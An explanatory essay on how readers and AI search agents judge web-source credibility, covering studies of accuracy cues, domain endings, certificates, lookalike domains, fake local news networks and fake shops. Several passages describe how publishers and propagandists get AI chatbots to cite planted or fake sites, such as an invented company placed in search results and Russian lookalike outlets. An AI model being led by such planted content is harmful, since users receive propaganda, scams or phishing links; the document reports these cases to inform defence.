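In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) reported what they believed was the largest study of the subject up to then. They chose 100 live websites, ten in each of ten categories such as health, finance and news. Each of the 2,684 participants visited two randomly assigned sites from one category, said which was more credible, and could add comments. The team recruited through charities and gave $5 to a charity for each completed response, so the sample did not represent web users as a whole.

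Two coders labelled the 2,440 comments by topic, and a third settled their disagreements. A comment could receive several labels, so one that described a site as more professional-looking but more biased counted under both design and bias.

| What the comment mentioned | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Visual design | 46.1% |
| Structure of the information | 28.5% |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% |
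| The company's motive | 15.5% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Name recognition and reputation | 14.1% |
| Advertising | 13.8% |
| Tone of the writing | 9.0% |
| Who runs the site | 8.8% |
| Privacy policy | under 1% |

Design came up most often for finance sites, in 54.6% of comments, and less often for health (41.8%) and news (39.6%). In a parallel study, eight health experts and seven finance experts rated the same sites in their own fields. They cared far less about appearance and more about the breadth, depth and quality of the information.

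The comments record what people mentioned, which may differ from what swayed them. Colour and layout are easy to describe, but a famous name may influence a reader who never thinks to mention it. Fogg and colleagues also didn't check the accuracy of any of the sites, so their figures can't show whether the better-looking sites were more accurate.

An earlier poll of 1,500 American internet users had produced a very different picture. People in the poll called a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, but participants in the later study almost never mentioned one. Fogg explained the mismatch with prominence-interpretation theory, which holds that a cue affects a reader only if the reader notices it and then reads something into it:

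effect on credibility = prominence × interpretation

Prominence is the chance that the reader notices the cue, and interpretation is how much it then raises or lowers the reader's opinion. Suppose a good privacy policy adds 10 points to a site's credibility for anyone who sees it, but only one visitor in 100 does. Its average effect is 0.1 points. A pleasant colour scheme that adds 2 points and is seen by everybody has twenty times the effect. A poll doesn't measure this difference because asking about a cue makes everyone notice it.

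For a search agent, a cue's prominence depends largely on the software that prepares the page. If the search tool converts pages to plain text, colours, fonts and logos disappear, so the cue that people mention most has no effect, although an agent that works from screenshots still sees it. An agent can also easily read the privacy policy, correction notice and small print that people skip. Research on human readers is therefore a poor guide to which cues an agent will notice.

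Newer surveys of readers have the same weakness as the poll. In *Health misinformation, digital health literacy, and attitudes toward science among university students*, 49% of 407 students said they looked for up-to-date content, 45% said they looked for information from health professionals, and 26% said they cross-checked several websites. Parents in regional Queensland interviewed for *Health Care and Health Information Access by Parents With Young Children* looked for government web addresses and authors with qualifications. A review of such research, *Consumer Evaluation of the Quality of Online Health Information*, found that 52% of the indicators people use concern a page's content, 25% its design and 23% its source. The review counted distinct indicators, while Fogg and colleagues counted how often people mentioned each one, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

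The other pages shown with a page can also change how credible it seems. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) had crowd workers and several language models rate web pages about COVID-19 treatments. The larger and newer models were better at telling credible pages from misinformation, but they tended to rate a misleading page higher when a more obviously bad one appeared beside it. Research on shoppers has long shown this decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar one look better. The crowd workers showed it too, but across fewer topics and conditions. These models are at least two years old, and newer ones may behave differently. An operator can avoid the problem by having the model rate each page separately.

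### Which cues go with accuracy

Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, used Yahoo, AltaVista and Google to find 100 pages on treating a child's fever at home. They scored each page with an instrument built from authoritative sources and sorted the pages into "more accurate" and "less accurate". They then calculated likelihood ratios for the presence and absence of cues that published guidelines recommended.

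Three cues correlated with accuracy: the HONcode logo, an organisational web address and, most weakly, a copyright notice. Neither naming the author nor the author's medical credentials correlated with accuracy. Advertising and out-of-date content, which the guidelines treated as warning signs, did not predict lower accuracy.

The HONcode logo marked sites that volunteered to follow the Health On the Net Foundation's code of conduct. Publishers who signed up may also have taken more care over their content. The foundation closed in 2022, so a logo on a page today shows at most that the site once met the code, and anyone can copy the image. A copyright notice has no obvious connection with accuracy. Around 2000 it may have distinguished professional publishers from amateurs, but website templates now add one automatically.

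*Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome* (Frické, Fallis and colleagues, 2005) also found that medical credentials, whether the author's or the sponsor's, did not indicate accuracy. Orthopaedic surgeons scored the content of 116 sites, and the study tested 29 cues against those scores. An unbiased presentation did indicate accuracy, though a reader may need to know the subject to recognise one. The only other cues that did so were the number of links to the site and Google's own rating of it, which raise the separate question of whether popular health sites are more accurate. With 29 cues to test, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would let one or two useless ones through by chance.

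The absence of advertising did not predict accuracy outside medicine either. *Indicators of accuracy for answers to ready reference questions on the Internet* (Fricke and Fallis, 2004) tested cues on the short factual questions that librarians usually answer from an almanac or encyclopaedia. Many of the commonly recommended cues did not correlate with accuracy, while links between sites again did better. Advertising is probably a poor cue because it funds careful newspapers as well as careless websites.

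The most detailed figures are for herbal medicine sites. For *Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information* (2004), researchers at the University of Texas Health Science Center and M.D. Anderson Cancer Center collected 150 sites from the first results pages of ten search engines, using queries such as "ginkgo and memory loss". Two clinically trained reviewers looked for statements that could cause physical harm, such as advice to take too high a dose. They worked from copies that kept each site's design and layout but left out its name, logos and web address, so that a famous name could not sway them. They found such statements on 38 of the 150 sites.

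The table gives the share of sites that displayed each cue. The likelihood ratio is calculated here from the raw counts, with the 112 sites without a harmful statement classed as accurate. A useful cue would have a ratio well above 1.

| Cue | Harmful sites | Other sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named author | 29% | 27% | 0.9 |
| Author's credentials | 8% | 12% | 1.6 |
| References | 37% | 36% | 1.0 |
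| Date of creation or update | 34% | 32% | 0.9 |
| Copyright notice | 82% | 66% | 0.8 |
| Clear sources | 82% | 62% | 0.8 |
| Editorial review process | 13% | 4% | 0.3 |

None of the 44 relationships tested passed the researchers' strict 1% threshold. Author's credentials had the best ratio, but only 17 sites displayed them, so chance could easily explain it. The last two cues in the table passed the looser 5% threshold, but they appeared more often on harmful sites. About two of the 44 tests would pass that threshold by chance. The copyright notice, which went with accuracy on fever pages, was also more common on harmful sites here, though not significantly. About three quarters of the herbal sites had commercial addresses, and a shop selling herbs is as likely as a hospital to display a copyright notice.

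This study included only 38 harmful sites, so it can rule out strong cues but not weak ones. A cue found on 30% of one group would have had to appear on about 60% of the other for the test to detect it reliably at that threshold.

*Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites* (Kunst, Groot and colleagues, 2002) examined 121 sites on five health topics: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, ankle sprain, emergency contraception, heavy periods and female sterilisation. Sites that named the source of their information, gave a date or graded the strength of their evidence tended to be more accurate, but the correlations were slight or at best moderate.

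Whether a site named a source could have helped only a little in identifying the most accurate sites, because 113 of the 121 sites named one. Even if all 28 of the most accurate sites had done so, 85 of the other 93, or 91%, would have done so too. The likelihood ratio could therefore not exceed 100/91, or about 1.1. Only 22 sites graded their evidence, so that feature could have distinguished the most accurate sites from the rest much better.

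In this study, "accuracy" meant the share of a clinical guideline's statements that a site covered. Sites in the top level covered more than two thirds of the statements, and sites in the bottom level covered less than one third. A page with only four sentences, all true, would land in the bottom level, and a long page could reach the top level despite a dangerous error. Completeness matters to patients, but a site can be incomplete without being wrong. Among the herbal sites, 97% left out something important, such as a drug interaction, while 25% made a harmful statement.

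Elmer Bernstam, who also worked on the herbal study, later led a larger study of web pages about breast cancer. HealthDay reported that the team judged 343 pages from five search engines and found inaccurate statements on only 5.2% of them. None of 15 quality criteria, including authors' credentials, references and editorial review, reliably identified those pages. Subject matter was a much better predictor, as the odds of an inaccurate statement were 15.6 times as high on pages that covered alternative medicine. That figure is imprecise because only 18 pages were inaccurate.

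All of these tests are about twenty years old, and five of the six concern health. The web has changed a lot since then, so their exact ratios are out of date. But that doesn't suggest the cues have improved, because publishers have had two decades to learn what readers look for.

### Why checklists fail

Teachers and librarians have turned these cues into checklists. A health course published by Lumen Learning teaches students to look for spelling errors and footnotes when judging accuracy. Upstate Medical University's *Quality of Online Health Information* starts with whether the page names an author, who should be a medical professional with expertise in the topic, then covers who pays for the page and how often the site is updated.

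The main problem with such lists is that the page's publisher supplies most of the answers. A supplement seller can type the right ones in a few minutes. Fallis divides the checking of information into four areas: authority, independent corroboration, plausibility and support, and presentation. A reader who stays on the page can judge presentation and some of the plausibility, but has only the publisher's own claims about authority and cannot check for independent corroboration.

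Many items also fail to distinguish between pages, because nearly all pages pass or nearly all fail. Among the herbal sites, 96% disclosed who owned them, so disclosure gives a reader little reason to prefer one site to another. Only 6% mentioned an editorial review, so requiring such a mention would exclude most of the good sites.

The items are also hard to apply consistently. Before the herbal study, the same researchers had two people check sites against 22 popular criteria, and the two agreed poorly on ten of them. Stricter definitions, fewer answer options and instructions on where to look raised agreement to an acceptable level on 15 of the 22. An operator who puts "prefer pages with clear sources" into a system prompt gives the model none of this help, so two runs of the same agent could judge the same page differently.

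Finally, a checklist grades the whole page, so Graedon's article on burns would pass most lists in spite of its sentence about ice.

Some checklist questions do better because they send the reader to other sources. Lumen Learning asks whether another source can verify the information, and Upstate Medical University tells readers to look the author up. Professional fact-checkers largely work this way. An agent needs an extra search to answer such a question, so an operator who wants the agent to ask it has to allow for the time and expense.

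### Fluent machine-written pages

Spelling, tone and polish may once have been some evidence that a page was accurate. A clean, well-organised page suggested that someone had spent time on it or paid an editor, and a writer who was careful with punctuation might also have been careful with facts such as drug doses. Language models have removed most of the work and expense of producing such a page.

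Suppose that 95% of accurate pages and 60% of inaccurate ones are free of obvious language errors. A clean page then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (95/60), and a page with errors has a ratio of one eighth (5/40). If 70% of all pages are accurate, a clean page has a 79% chance of being accurate and a page with errors has a 23% chance. If the writers of inaccurate pages start using a language model, and 95% of their pages become clean too, both ratios become 1 and language errors no longer help predict accuracy. The change is larger for pages with errors, because errors had been much stronger evidence of inaccuracy than clean writing was of accuracy.

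One of the two copied ice-pack pages, the Davis page, called a burn a "suntan", so anyone could tell that a program had reworded it. A current language model would reword the same text without such a mistake, and neither a reader nor an agent could easily tell that the result was a copy.

Completeness has lost value as a signal in the same way. Writing a page that covered every part of a fever guideline used to take knowledge, or at least patience. A language model can now do it in seconds and still get one dose wrong. This matters for the older research too, because the studies by Fallis and Frické and by Kunst and colleagues measured coverage as well as, or instead of, correctness. A machine-written page about St John's wort would probably mention the drug interactions that 83% of the herbal sites left out, which may help readers, but its thoroughness would no longer be evidence of a careful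 author.

Researchers who grade machine-written text have to score accuracy separately from other qualities. *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* used six criteria drawn from HONcode, the CRAAP test (a library checklist covering currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose) and four other schemes. Experts scored each answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, including scientific accuracy, comprehensiveness, understandability and source attribution. An answer with 3 for accuracy and 9 for each of the other five criteria would average 8, which would hide the low accuracy score.

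Polished writing may sway an AI search agent as much as it sways people. The AI search products that Zhang and colleagues studied tended to cite pages that were easier to read, and a publisher can now use language models to produce thousands of readable pages. Many model-written pages are accurate, however, so an agent that penalised smooth prose would lose good sources as well as bad ones.

### When weak cues add up

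Cues that are weak individually can be more informative together, up to a point. An agent could combine dates, authors and references, much as doctors diagnose from several symptoms when none is decisive. Suppose that five cues each appear on 65% of accurate pages and 50% of inaccurate ones, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.3. If the cues are independent, a page with all five has a combined ratio of 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, which raises a 70% chance of accuracy to about 90%.

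However, only about one accurate page in nine would have all five cues, since 0.65⁵ is 0.116. A more typical page has three of the five. Each missing cue has a ratio of 35/50, or 0.7, so the combined ratio is 1.3³ × 0.7², or about 1.08, which leaves the chance of accuracy at 72%.

The cues may also share a single cause. If a commercial website template supplies all five, including the date, the author box and the copyright line, they appear together or not at all. Together they then multiply the odds of accuracy by only 1.3, which raises the chance of accuracy from 70% to 75%.

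Counting the criteria a site met was a poor way to predict harm or inaccuracy. The herbal study found no significant difference in harm between sites that met more of the 15 criteria and sites that met fewer. An earlier, preliminary study of breast cancer sites by the same group had suggested that sites meeting more criteria made fewer false statements. The later sample of 343 pages showed a relationship in the same direction, but the number of criteria a page met accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in whether it contained an inaccuracy.

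Counting cues may be a poor way to combine them, because it gives a useless cue the same weight as a useful one and adds a point even for a cue that is more common on inaccurate pages. An operator could instead estimate a weight for each cue from pages whose accuracy is known, then test the weights on a separate set of such pages. This needs far more data than the early researchers had. One cue in the example above had shares of 65% and 50%. If 5.2% of pages contain an error, as with breast cancer, it would take a random sample of about 1,700 pages to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Fitting weights for fifteen cues at once would take more.

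Such a score works best where publishers have no reason to game it, for example in an archive of old pages or on hobby sites that sell nothing. Combining cues makes the score harder to fake only if at least some of the cues are hard to fake. Five cues that each take a minute to type take five minutes in total, and a spammer who generates pages with a program has to type them only once.

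## What do a web address and its security certificate show?

A web address and a security certificate come partly from outsiders, unlike an author box or a list of references. A registry grants the name, and a certificate authority checks who controls it. This makes a few kinds of address hard to fake, but the outsiders check only who holds the name, not whether the holder publishes the truth. A familiar domain can still help an agent find accurate pages, because it identifies a publisher whose record someone may know. Web users learned over two decades to look for the certificate, but it now gives almost no evidence about whether a source is reliable.

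### Reading an address

In the invented address `https://clinic.example.edu/burns/ice.html`, `https` means that the connection is encrypted. The host name is `clinic.example.edu`, which is easiest to understand from right to left. `.edu` is the ending, or top-level domain. `example.edu` is the registered domain, which an organisation applied for and can lose. `clinic` is a subdomain, which the holder of `example.edu` can create without asking anyone. Everything after the host name is the path, which works like a folder and a file name.

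Some endings have two parts, such as `.co.uk` in `bbc.co.uk`, so software needs a list of them to find the registered domain. Volunteers at Mozilla maintain one, the Public Suffix List. It also covers hosting services that give each customer a subdomain. For example, `alice.github.io` is Alice's site, which GitHub hosts but doesn't edit.

Only the registered domain identifies who is responsible for a web page. `nih.gov.example.com` and `example.com/nih.gov` both belong to whoever holds `example.com`. Google's Chrome team wrote in 2020 that a misleading brand name in the path had fooled more than 60% of users in one study. A language model could make the same mistake, so it is better for an operator to extract the registered domain with ordinary code and give it to the model separately.

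### What the endings certify

| Ending | Who may register a name | What the ending shows |
|---|---|---|
| .gov | US federal, state, local and tribal bodies, after a check by the US cybersecurity agency CISA | A US public body holds the name |
| .edu | Accredited US colleges and universities, plus anyone who held a name before late October 2001 | An accredited US institution very probably holds the name |
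| .org | Anyone | Nothing about the holder |
| .com | Anyone | Nothing about the holder |

Academia.edu, a company that hosts research papers, has a .edu address because of the exception for early holders. The .org ending misleads more people, because many think it marks a charity. For years the white supremacist forum Stormfront ran martinlutherking.org, a site that attacked King. In the fever study by Fallis and Frické, a .org address correlated with accuracy, but that can only reflect who happened to choose .org around 2000.

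Other countries have their own restricted endings, such as gov.uk, ac.uk and gov.cn. A few newer endings certify more than identity. For example, the US association of state pharmacy boards runs .pharmacy and admits only sellers that meet its legal and safety standards.

A restricted address ending is the strongest evidence when the organization that holds it decides the fact in question. A state election office, for example, can hardly be wrong about which form it accepts. But AI answers don't always mention these official sites. States United collected nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting in six US states in late 2025 and early 2026. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%.

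A public body can be wrong about science, or can change its position for political reasons. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote a page on vaccines and autism. The new text called the claim that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", although large studies in several countries had found no link. The page was still on cdc.gov and still had a valid certificate.

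### Choosing pages by address alone

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) provides the best evidence that addresses help. It tested whether a model could improve its answers by judging sources before reading them. The researchers wrote 120 yes/no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D prevents heart disease and cancer. For each question, they collected ten pages through Bing, deliberately mixing well-linked sites with obscure ones.

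To filter the pages, a model first saw only the ten addresses and scored each from 0 to 9 for authority. It then answered the question from the one, three or five highest-scoring pages. For comparison, the same model answered from all ten pages, or from pages it had picked for relevance or usefulness after reading them. The table shows the share of correct answers when the model kept one page.

| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most authoritative address |
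|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 48.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 42.5% | 63.3% |

Every model was more accurate with the address filter, whether it kept one, three or five pages. Accuracy was between 51% and 58% without the filter and between 63% and 77% with it. At its best setting, Qwen3-14B answered 92 questions correctly, up from 70 without the filter. Choosing pages by relevance mostly lowered accuracy, and choosing by usefulness helped less than choosing by address. The models therefore picked better pages from the addresses alone than from reading the text, at least for these fairly small models with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

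The size of the gain is less certain. With 120 questions, chance alone could shift each accuracy figure by about eight percentage points. Yao and colleagues mixed the sources on purpose, so the filter had more bad pages to remove than it might find in ordinary search results, and the unfiltered models were right little more than half the time. Also, if the researchers took the correct answers from the kind of institution that the filter favours, part of the gain would come from that overlap.

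The test also included no attacks, such as a hijacked university address or a registered name resembling a hospital's, and a filter that reads only addresses cannot detect either. The models rated restricted endings highly, giving .gov domains an average of between 8.2 and 9.0 out of 9, while those domains averaged 5.7 on PageRank, a score based on links. Qwen3-32B gave a 9 to the education department of Xinjiang, which had a PageRank of 2. Yao and colleagues defend such scores, arguing that only official bodies can register these names. That is reasonable for a department's own announcements, but the models would give the same 9 to a spam file placed on its server.

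When the models saw no page text, fame also led them to overrate social media platforms, where anyone can post. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave a score of 6 to Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum with a PageRank of 0. Showing page text lowered these platforms' average scores, but it usually made the models worse at ranking domains overall, perhaps because long extracts distracted them from the domain names.

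### How well do models know news outlets?

Most news sites use address endings that are open to anyone, so an agent has to know something about the publisher. Several organisations employ people to rate outlets. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings in *High Level of Correspondence Across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* (2023). They found that the sets largely agreed and combined them into one list of 11,520 sites. This agreement suggests that the ratings don't just reflect one organisation's taste, but raters who share criteria can also share mistakes. NewsGuard, one of the six, gives 22 of its 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 25 for disclosures, such as naming the owner and authors. Similar disclosures didn't predict accuracy on health sites.

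*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) uses the combined list as a reference to test how much of this information models have already learned. The current version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all from 2024. For each of 7,523 sites, the models received only the domain name and had to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or return −1 if they had no information about it.

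Spearman's ρ is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. By this measure, the models agreed strongly with each other, with an average ρ of 0.79, but only moderately with the experts, at 0.50. If an operator asks a second company's model to confirm a rating, it will therefore often agree, but its agreement is weak evidence that the rating is correct. The models also leaned towards liberal outlets by default, and telling them to answer as a Democrat or a Republican shifted their ratings in the expected direction.

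Larger models were more likely to report a site as unfamiliar, while smaller ones were more likely to guess or confuse it with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's site, although nobody was trying to deceive them.

These correlations describe what a model remembers without searching. A current agent can look up an outlet or a company, and the newest models seem more willing to treat missing information as a warning. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment in which the marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in at least 94% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest of the nine, was the only one that consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.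 One experiment by a marketing agency is thin evidence, but declining to recommend an unknown name is better than guessing.

### Lookalike names

An impostor can exploit a publisher's reputation by registering its name with a different domain ending. In 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed a Russian campaign that it named Doppelganger. The campaign had copied the page designs of at least 17 media outlets, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*, and filled them with false stories. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains. One was washingtonpost.pm, which uses the country code of Saint Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland.

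A program that compared the registered domain with washingtonpost.com would reject this address every time, but a language model that goes by general resemblance might accept it. In 2025 the rating firm NewsGuard found that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). Luo (2025) showed AI search engines mistaking a phishing site, which imitates a real site to steal passwords or money, for the official site. Those engines used Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o1, which are now well out of date. Lawfare argues that state propaganda outlets imitate legitimate media partly to get their claims into language models.

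Links to fraudulent login pages are rarer in ordinary use than such demonstrations might suggest. In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company Netcraft asked four AI products about the login pages of large banks and shops. Roughly 49 of the 2,905 answers, or about 1.7%, contained a malicious link. That is still a lot for a bank customer, and checking links against an exact list of official domains would prevent it.

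### Local newspapers without reporters

Checking a web address for an exact match doesn't help when a fake site isn't imitating a particular outlet. A site called the *Kalamazoo Beacon* sounds like a local newspaper, but there is no real *Beacon* to compare it with. Political groups on both sides in the United States have used such names for years. Metric Media set up as many as 1,200 conservative sites of this kind before the 2020 election, according to the New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters*. Foreign propagandists have copied the method. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian network of 167 supposed local news sites, and a third of the answers repeated them.

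*Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) describes a 2026 NewsGuard audit of how often chatbots cite such sites. NewsGuard put election questions to seven chatbots and checked the 168 answers for links to twelve partisan sites styled as local news, six on the left and six on the right. It found at least one such link in 48.2% of the answers. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 17 of 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok the lowest, at 7 of 24 (29.2%). With only 24 answers per chatbot, small differences between them mean little.

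Only one of the 168 answers described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones, but they had also published much more during the period.

The audit overstates how often a typical voter would see these sites, because NewsGuard built its questions around them. NewsGuard also counted citations rather than errors, and a partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells source ratings, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

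A month later NPR, which doesn't sell a remedy for the problem, found something similar. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT was using sites of unknown origin while Google's products avoided them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked 37 questions about candidates. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers and Gemini in none, though Gemini declined to answer seven times. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Beacon*, where all 16 stories were about McCann.

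NPR ran each question once, and the results might vary between runs. But after OpenAI responded to the findings, NPR repeated one query five times, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time. Google search might not have done much better a few weeks earlier. In early October, at least one of the sites ranked above Ballotpedia, an established election reference, until Google removed the site for breaking Google's policies.

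Public records would have given an agent a reason for caution here, because all the sites were set up on September 15, about five weeks before NPR asked its questions. An agent can look up a registration date in about a second. A recent date doesn't show that a newspaper is fake, since real newspapers start up too, but a new site is worth checking further if every article on it praises one candidate.

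How often agents cite bad sites depends heavily on the question. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that nearly 99% of the sources cited by models with search had a "generally credible" rating from NewsGuard. Those models were checking factual claims, and good sources were easy to find: they cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact most. By contrast, few reporters cover a city council race, and a partisan site may be the only one with a page on each candidate. Search engines have this problem too. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines on false foreign narratives. The chatbots failed less often, but state-aligned media appeared at similar rates in both.

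### Fake shops

Shoppers face the same difficulty with brand names. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, described an audit by Podqi, which asked chatbots about 151 brands, both where to buy them and what their regional websites were. Podqi counted sites that impersonated a retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold knockoffs. Perplexity showed such a site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%.

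Of the chatbot answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Podqi decided which sites counted as risky. It sells brand protection, so it gains if companies worry about fake shops.

Small brands and questions about regional sites produced the most risky results. This is probably because a genuine brand may use a different address for each country, so an unfamiliar country ending doesn't look wrong. Small brands may also have hardly any pages linking to their real shop, while famous brands have many.

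A defunct retailer is even easier to impersonate, because no official site is left to compare with the copy. Android Authority described how scammers copied the online shop of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe chain, after it stopped operating as an independent retailer. Some of the copies appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results.

### Names that change hands

Domain names are leased, and a new holder inherits the links, bookmarks and reputation that the previous holder earned. *The Hairpin*, a well-regarded women's website, stopped publishing in 2018. *Wired* reported in early 2024 that a Serbian entrepreneur had bought the address and filled it with machine-written articles. Some of the old articles remained, with men's names in place of the names of the women who wrote them. A model that learned about *The Hairpin* from text written before 2018 would rate the new site by the old one's reputation.

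Google banned the practice in March 2024 under the name "expired domain abuse". One of its examples is a site that sells commercial medical products at an address once used by a medical charity. A rating list also goes out of date when an address changes owners. If an outlet's address gets a new owner in June and the raters don't check it again until December, an agent that uses the list will apply the old owner's rating to the new owner for six months.

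The registration date reveals only some of these purchases. The record shows a new creation date if the name lapsed completely before the buyer registered it, but usually keeps the original date if the buyer acquired it before then, for example at an auction. An agent that preferred old domains would then be easier to fool, because a buyer can simply buy an old one. A sudden change in a site's subject is better evidence of a purchase, and archived copies of its pages would show it.

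### Trusted sites with strangers' pages

Other attackers take over subdomains without controlling the registered domain. Those who hijacked subdomains at Berkeley, Columbia and Washington University exploited forgotten directory entries. In 2025 the security company Infoblox reported that a group it calls Hazy Hawk had taken over subdomains of cdc.gov in the same way and used them to send visitors towards scams.

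An attacker can also put a single file on an official server, which takes even less skill. In June 2023 *TechCrunch* reported that scammers had placed PDF advertisements for hacking services on the websites of several US states, counties and universities. Some of those sites let anyone upload a document through a form, so the file got an official address without any official having read it. An operator can reduce this risk by giving less weight to uploaded files, or by checking whether any page on the same site links to them.

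Some publishers lease parts of their sites to companies that write coupons, product reviews or loan comparisons, and these pages rank well in search results because of the publisher's name. In November 2023, *Futurism* reported that *Sports Illustrated* had run product reviews under the names of authors who did not exist, with computer-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher said that an outside contractor, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews. An agent that trusted the magazine's sports reporting would have had no reason to trust its product reviews.

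Google calls this "site reputation abuse", which means publishing third-party pages on a site to exploit the ranking it has already earned. Google began enforcing a rule against the practice in May 2024 and clarified that November that the rule applies even when the publisher is involved in the pages. Publishers object that commercial partnerships pay for journalism. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act into whether the policy treats publishers unfairly, and said it aimed to finish within a year. Google called the inquiry misguided and pointed out that a German court had already rejected a similar complaint.

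If Google weakened the rule in Europe, agents that rely on its rankings would see more of these pages there. An agent that uses a different search tool may not have the rule's protection at all, but it could look for a label such as "partner content" or check whether the page's author has written for other parts of the site.

### What a certificate proves

Web addresses that begin with `https` use Transport Layer Security (TLS). TLS relies on certificates, which are files in which a certificate authority, a company or charity that browsers trust, confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. When a browser connects, the server sends its certificate. The browser checks the authority's signature, the name and the expiry date, and the server proves that it holds the matching secret key. The two then agree on a session key and encrypt everything that follows, so nobody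 on the network between them can read or alter the page. None of these steps involves checking what the page says.

| Level | What the authority checks | What a visitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Domain validation | The applicant controls the name | The connection goes to whoever controls the name |
| Organisation validation | Also that a real organisation made the request | The organisation's name |
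| Extended validation | Also the organisation's legal registration and address, under stricter rules | The name of a legal entity and where it is registered |

Domain validation takes seconds and needs no human. The certificate authority issues a random code, the applicant places it on the website or in the domain's DNS records, and the authority checks that it is there. The people behind washingtonpost.pm could pass this test without deception because they controlled that domain. Someone who has hijacked a university subdomain can usually pass it too.

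Extended-validation certificates cost more but can still mislead, because two companies in different places can have the same name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. Browsers then displayed the same company name for his site as for the well-known payments firm. Carroll reported spending about $177 and less than an hour on it.

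The model in a search agent usually doesn't receive a site's certificate. The software that fetches a page checks the certificate and passes on the text, so the model receives at most the `https` in the address. Writing "prefer secure sites" in a system prompt would rule out very little, because nearly the whole web uses `https`.

### How the padlock lost its value

For most of the web's history, browsers showed a padlock beside the address when the connection was encrypted, and banks and consumer groups told people to look for it. Early on, certificates cost money and took some effort to install, so few phishers had them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015 and issued certificates free and automatically. Legitimate sites benefited, but so did phishers. In March 2017 The SSL Store, a certificate reseller, counted more than 15,000 Let's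 Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the name and estimated from a sample that nearly all were for phishing.

According to the security company PhishLabs, under 5% of phishing sites used encryption at the end of 2016, about 25% in the third quarter of 2017, 49% a year later and 84% by the end of 2020. Honest sites were also adopting encryption over these years, partly because browsers had begun to mark unencrypted pages as not secure. In Firefox, about half of page loads were encrypted at the end of 2016 and about 84% at the end of 2020. These figures give a rough likelihood ratio if ordinary page loads stand in for honest sites.

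| | End of 2016 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page loads with encryption | about 50% | about 84% |
| Phishing sites with encryption | under 5% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio with a padlock | at least 10 | about 1 |
| Likelihood ratio without a padlock | about 0.5 | about 1 |

If a link in a suspicious email had an even chance of being legitimate, a padlock would have raised that chance to at least 91% in 2016 but left it at 50% in 2020. Page loads overstate the 2016 ratio somewhat, because people spend most of their time on large sites, which adopted encryption first. A Mozilla scan in October 2016 found encryption on about a third of the million most popular sites. That would make the 2016 ratio about 7, so the fall by 2020 is steep on either measure.

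Even the 2016 ratio measured whether sites were honest about their identity, not whether their content was accurate. A site that sincerely gave wrong advice, such as putting ice on burns, could get a padlock just as a hospital's site could.

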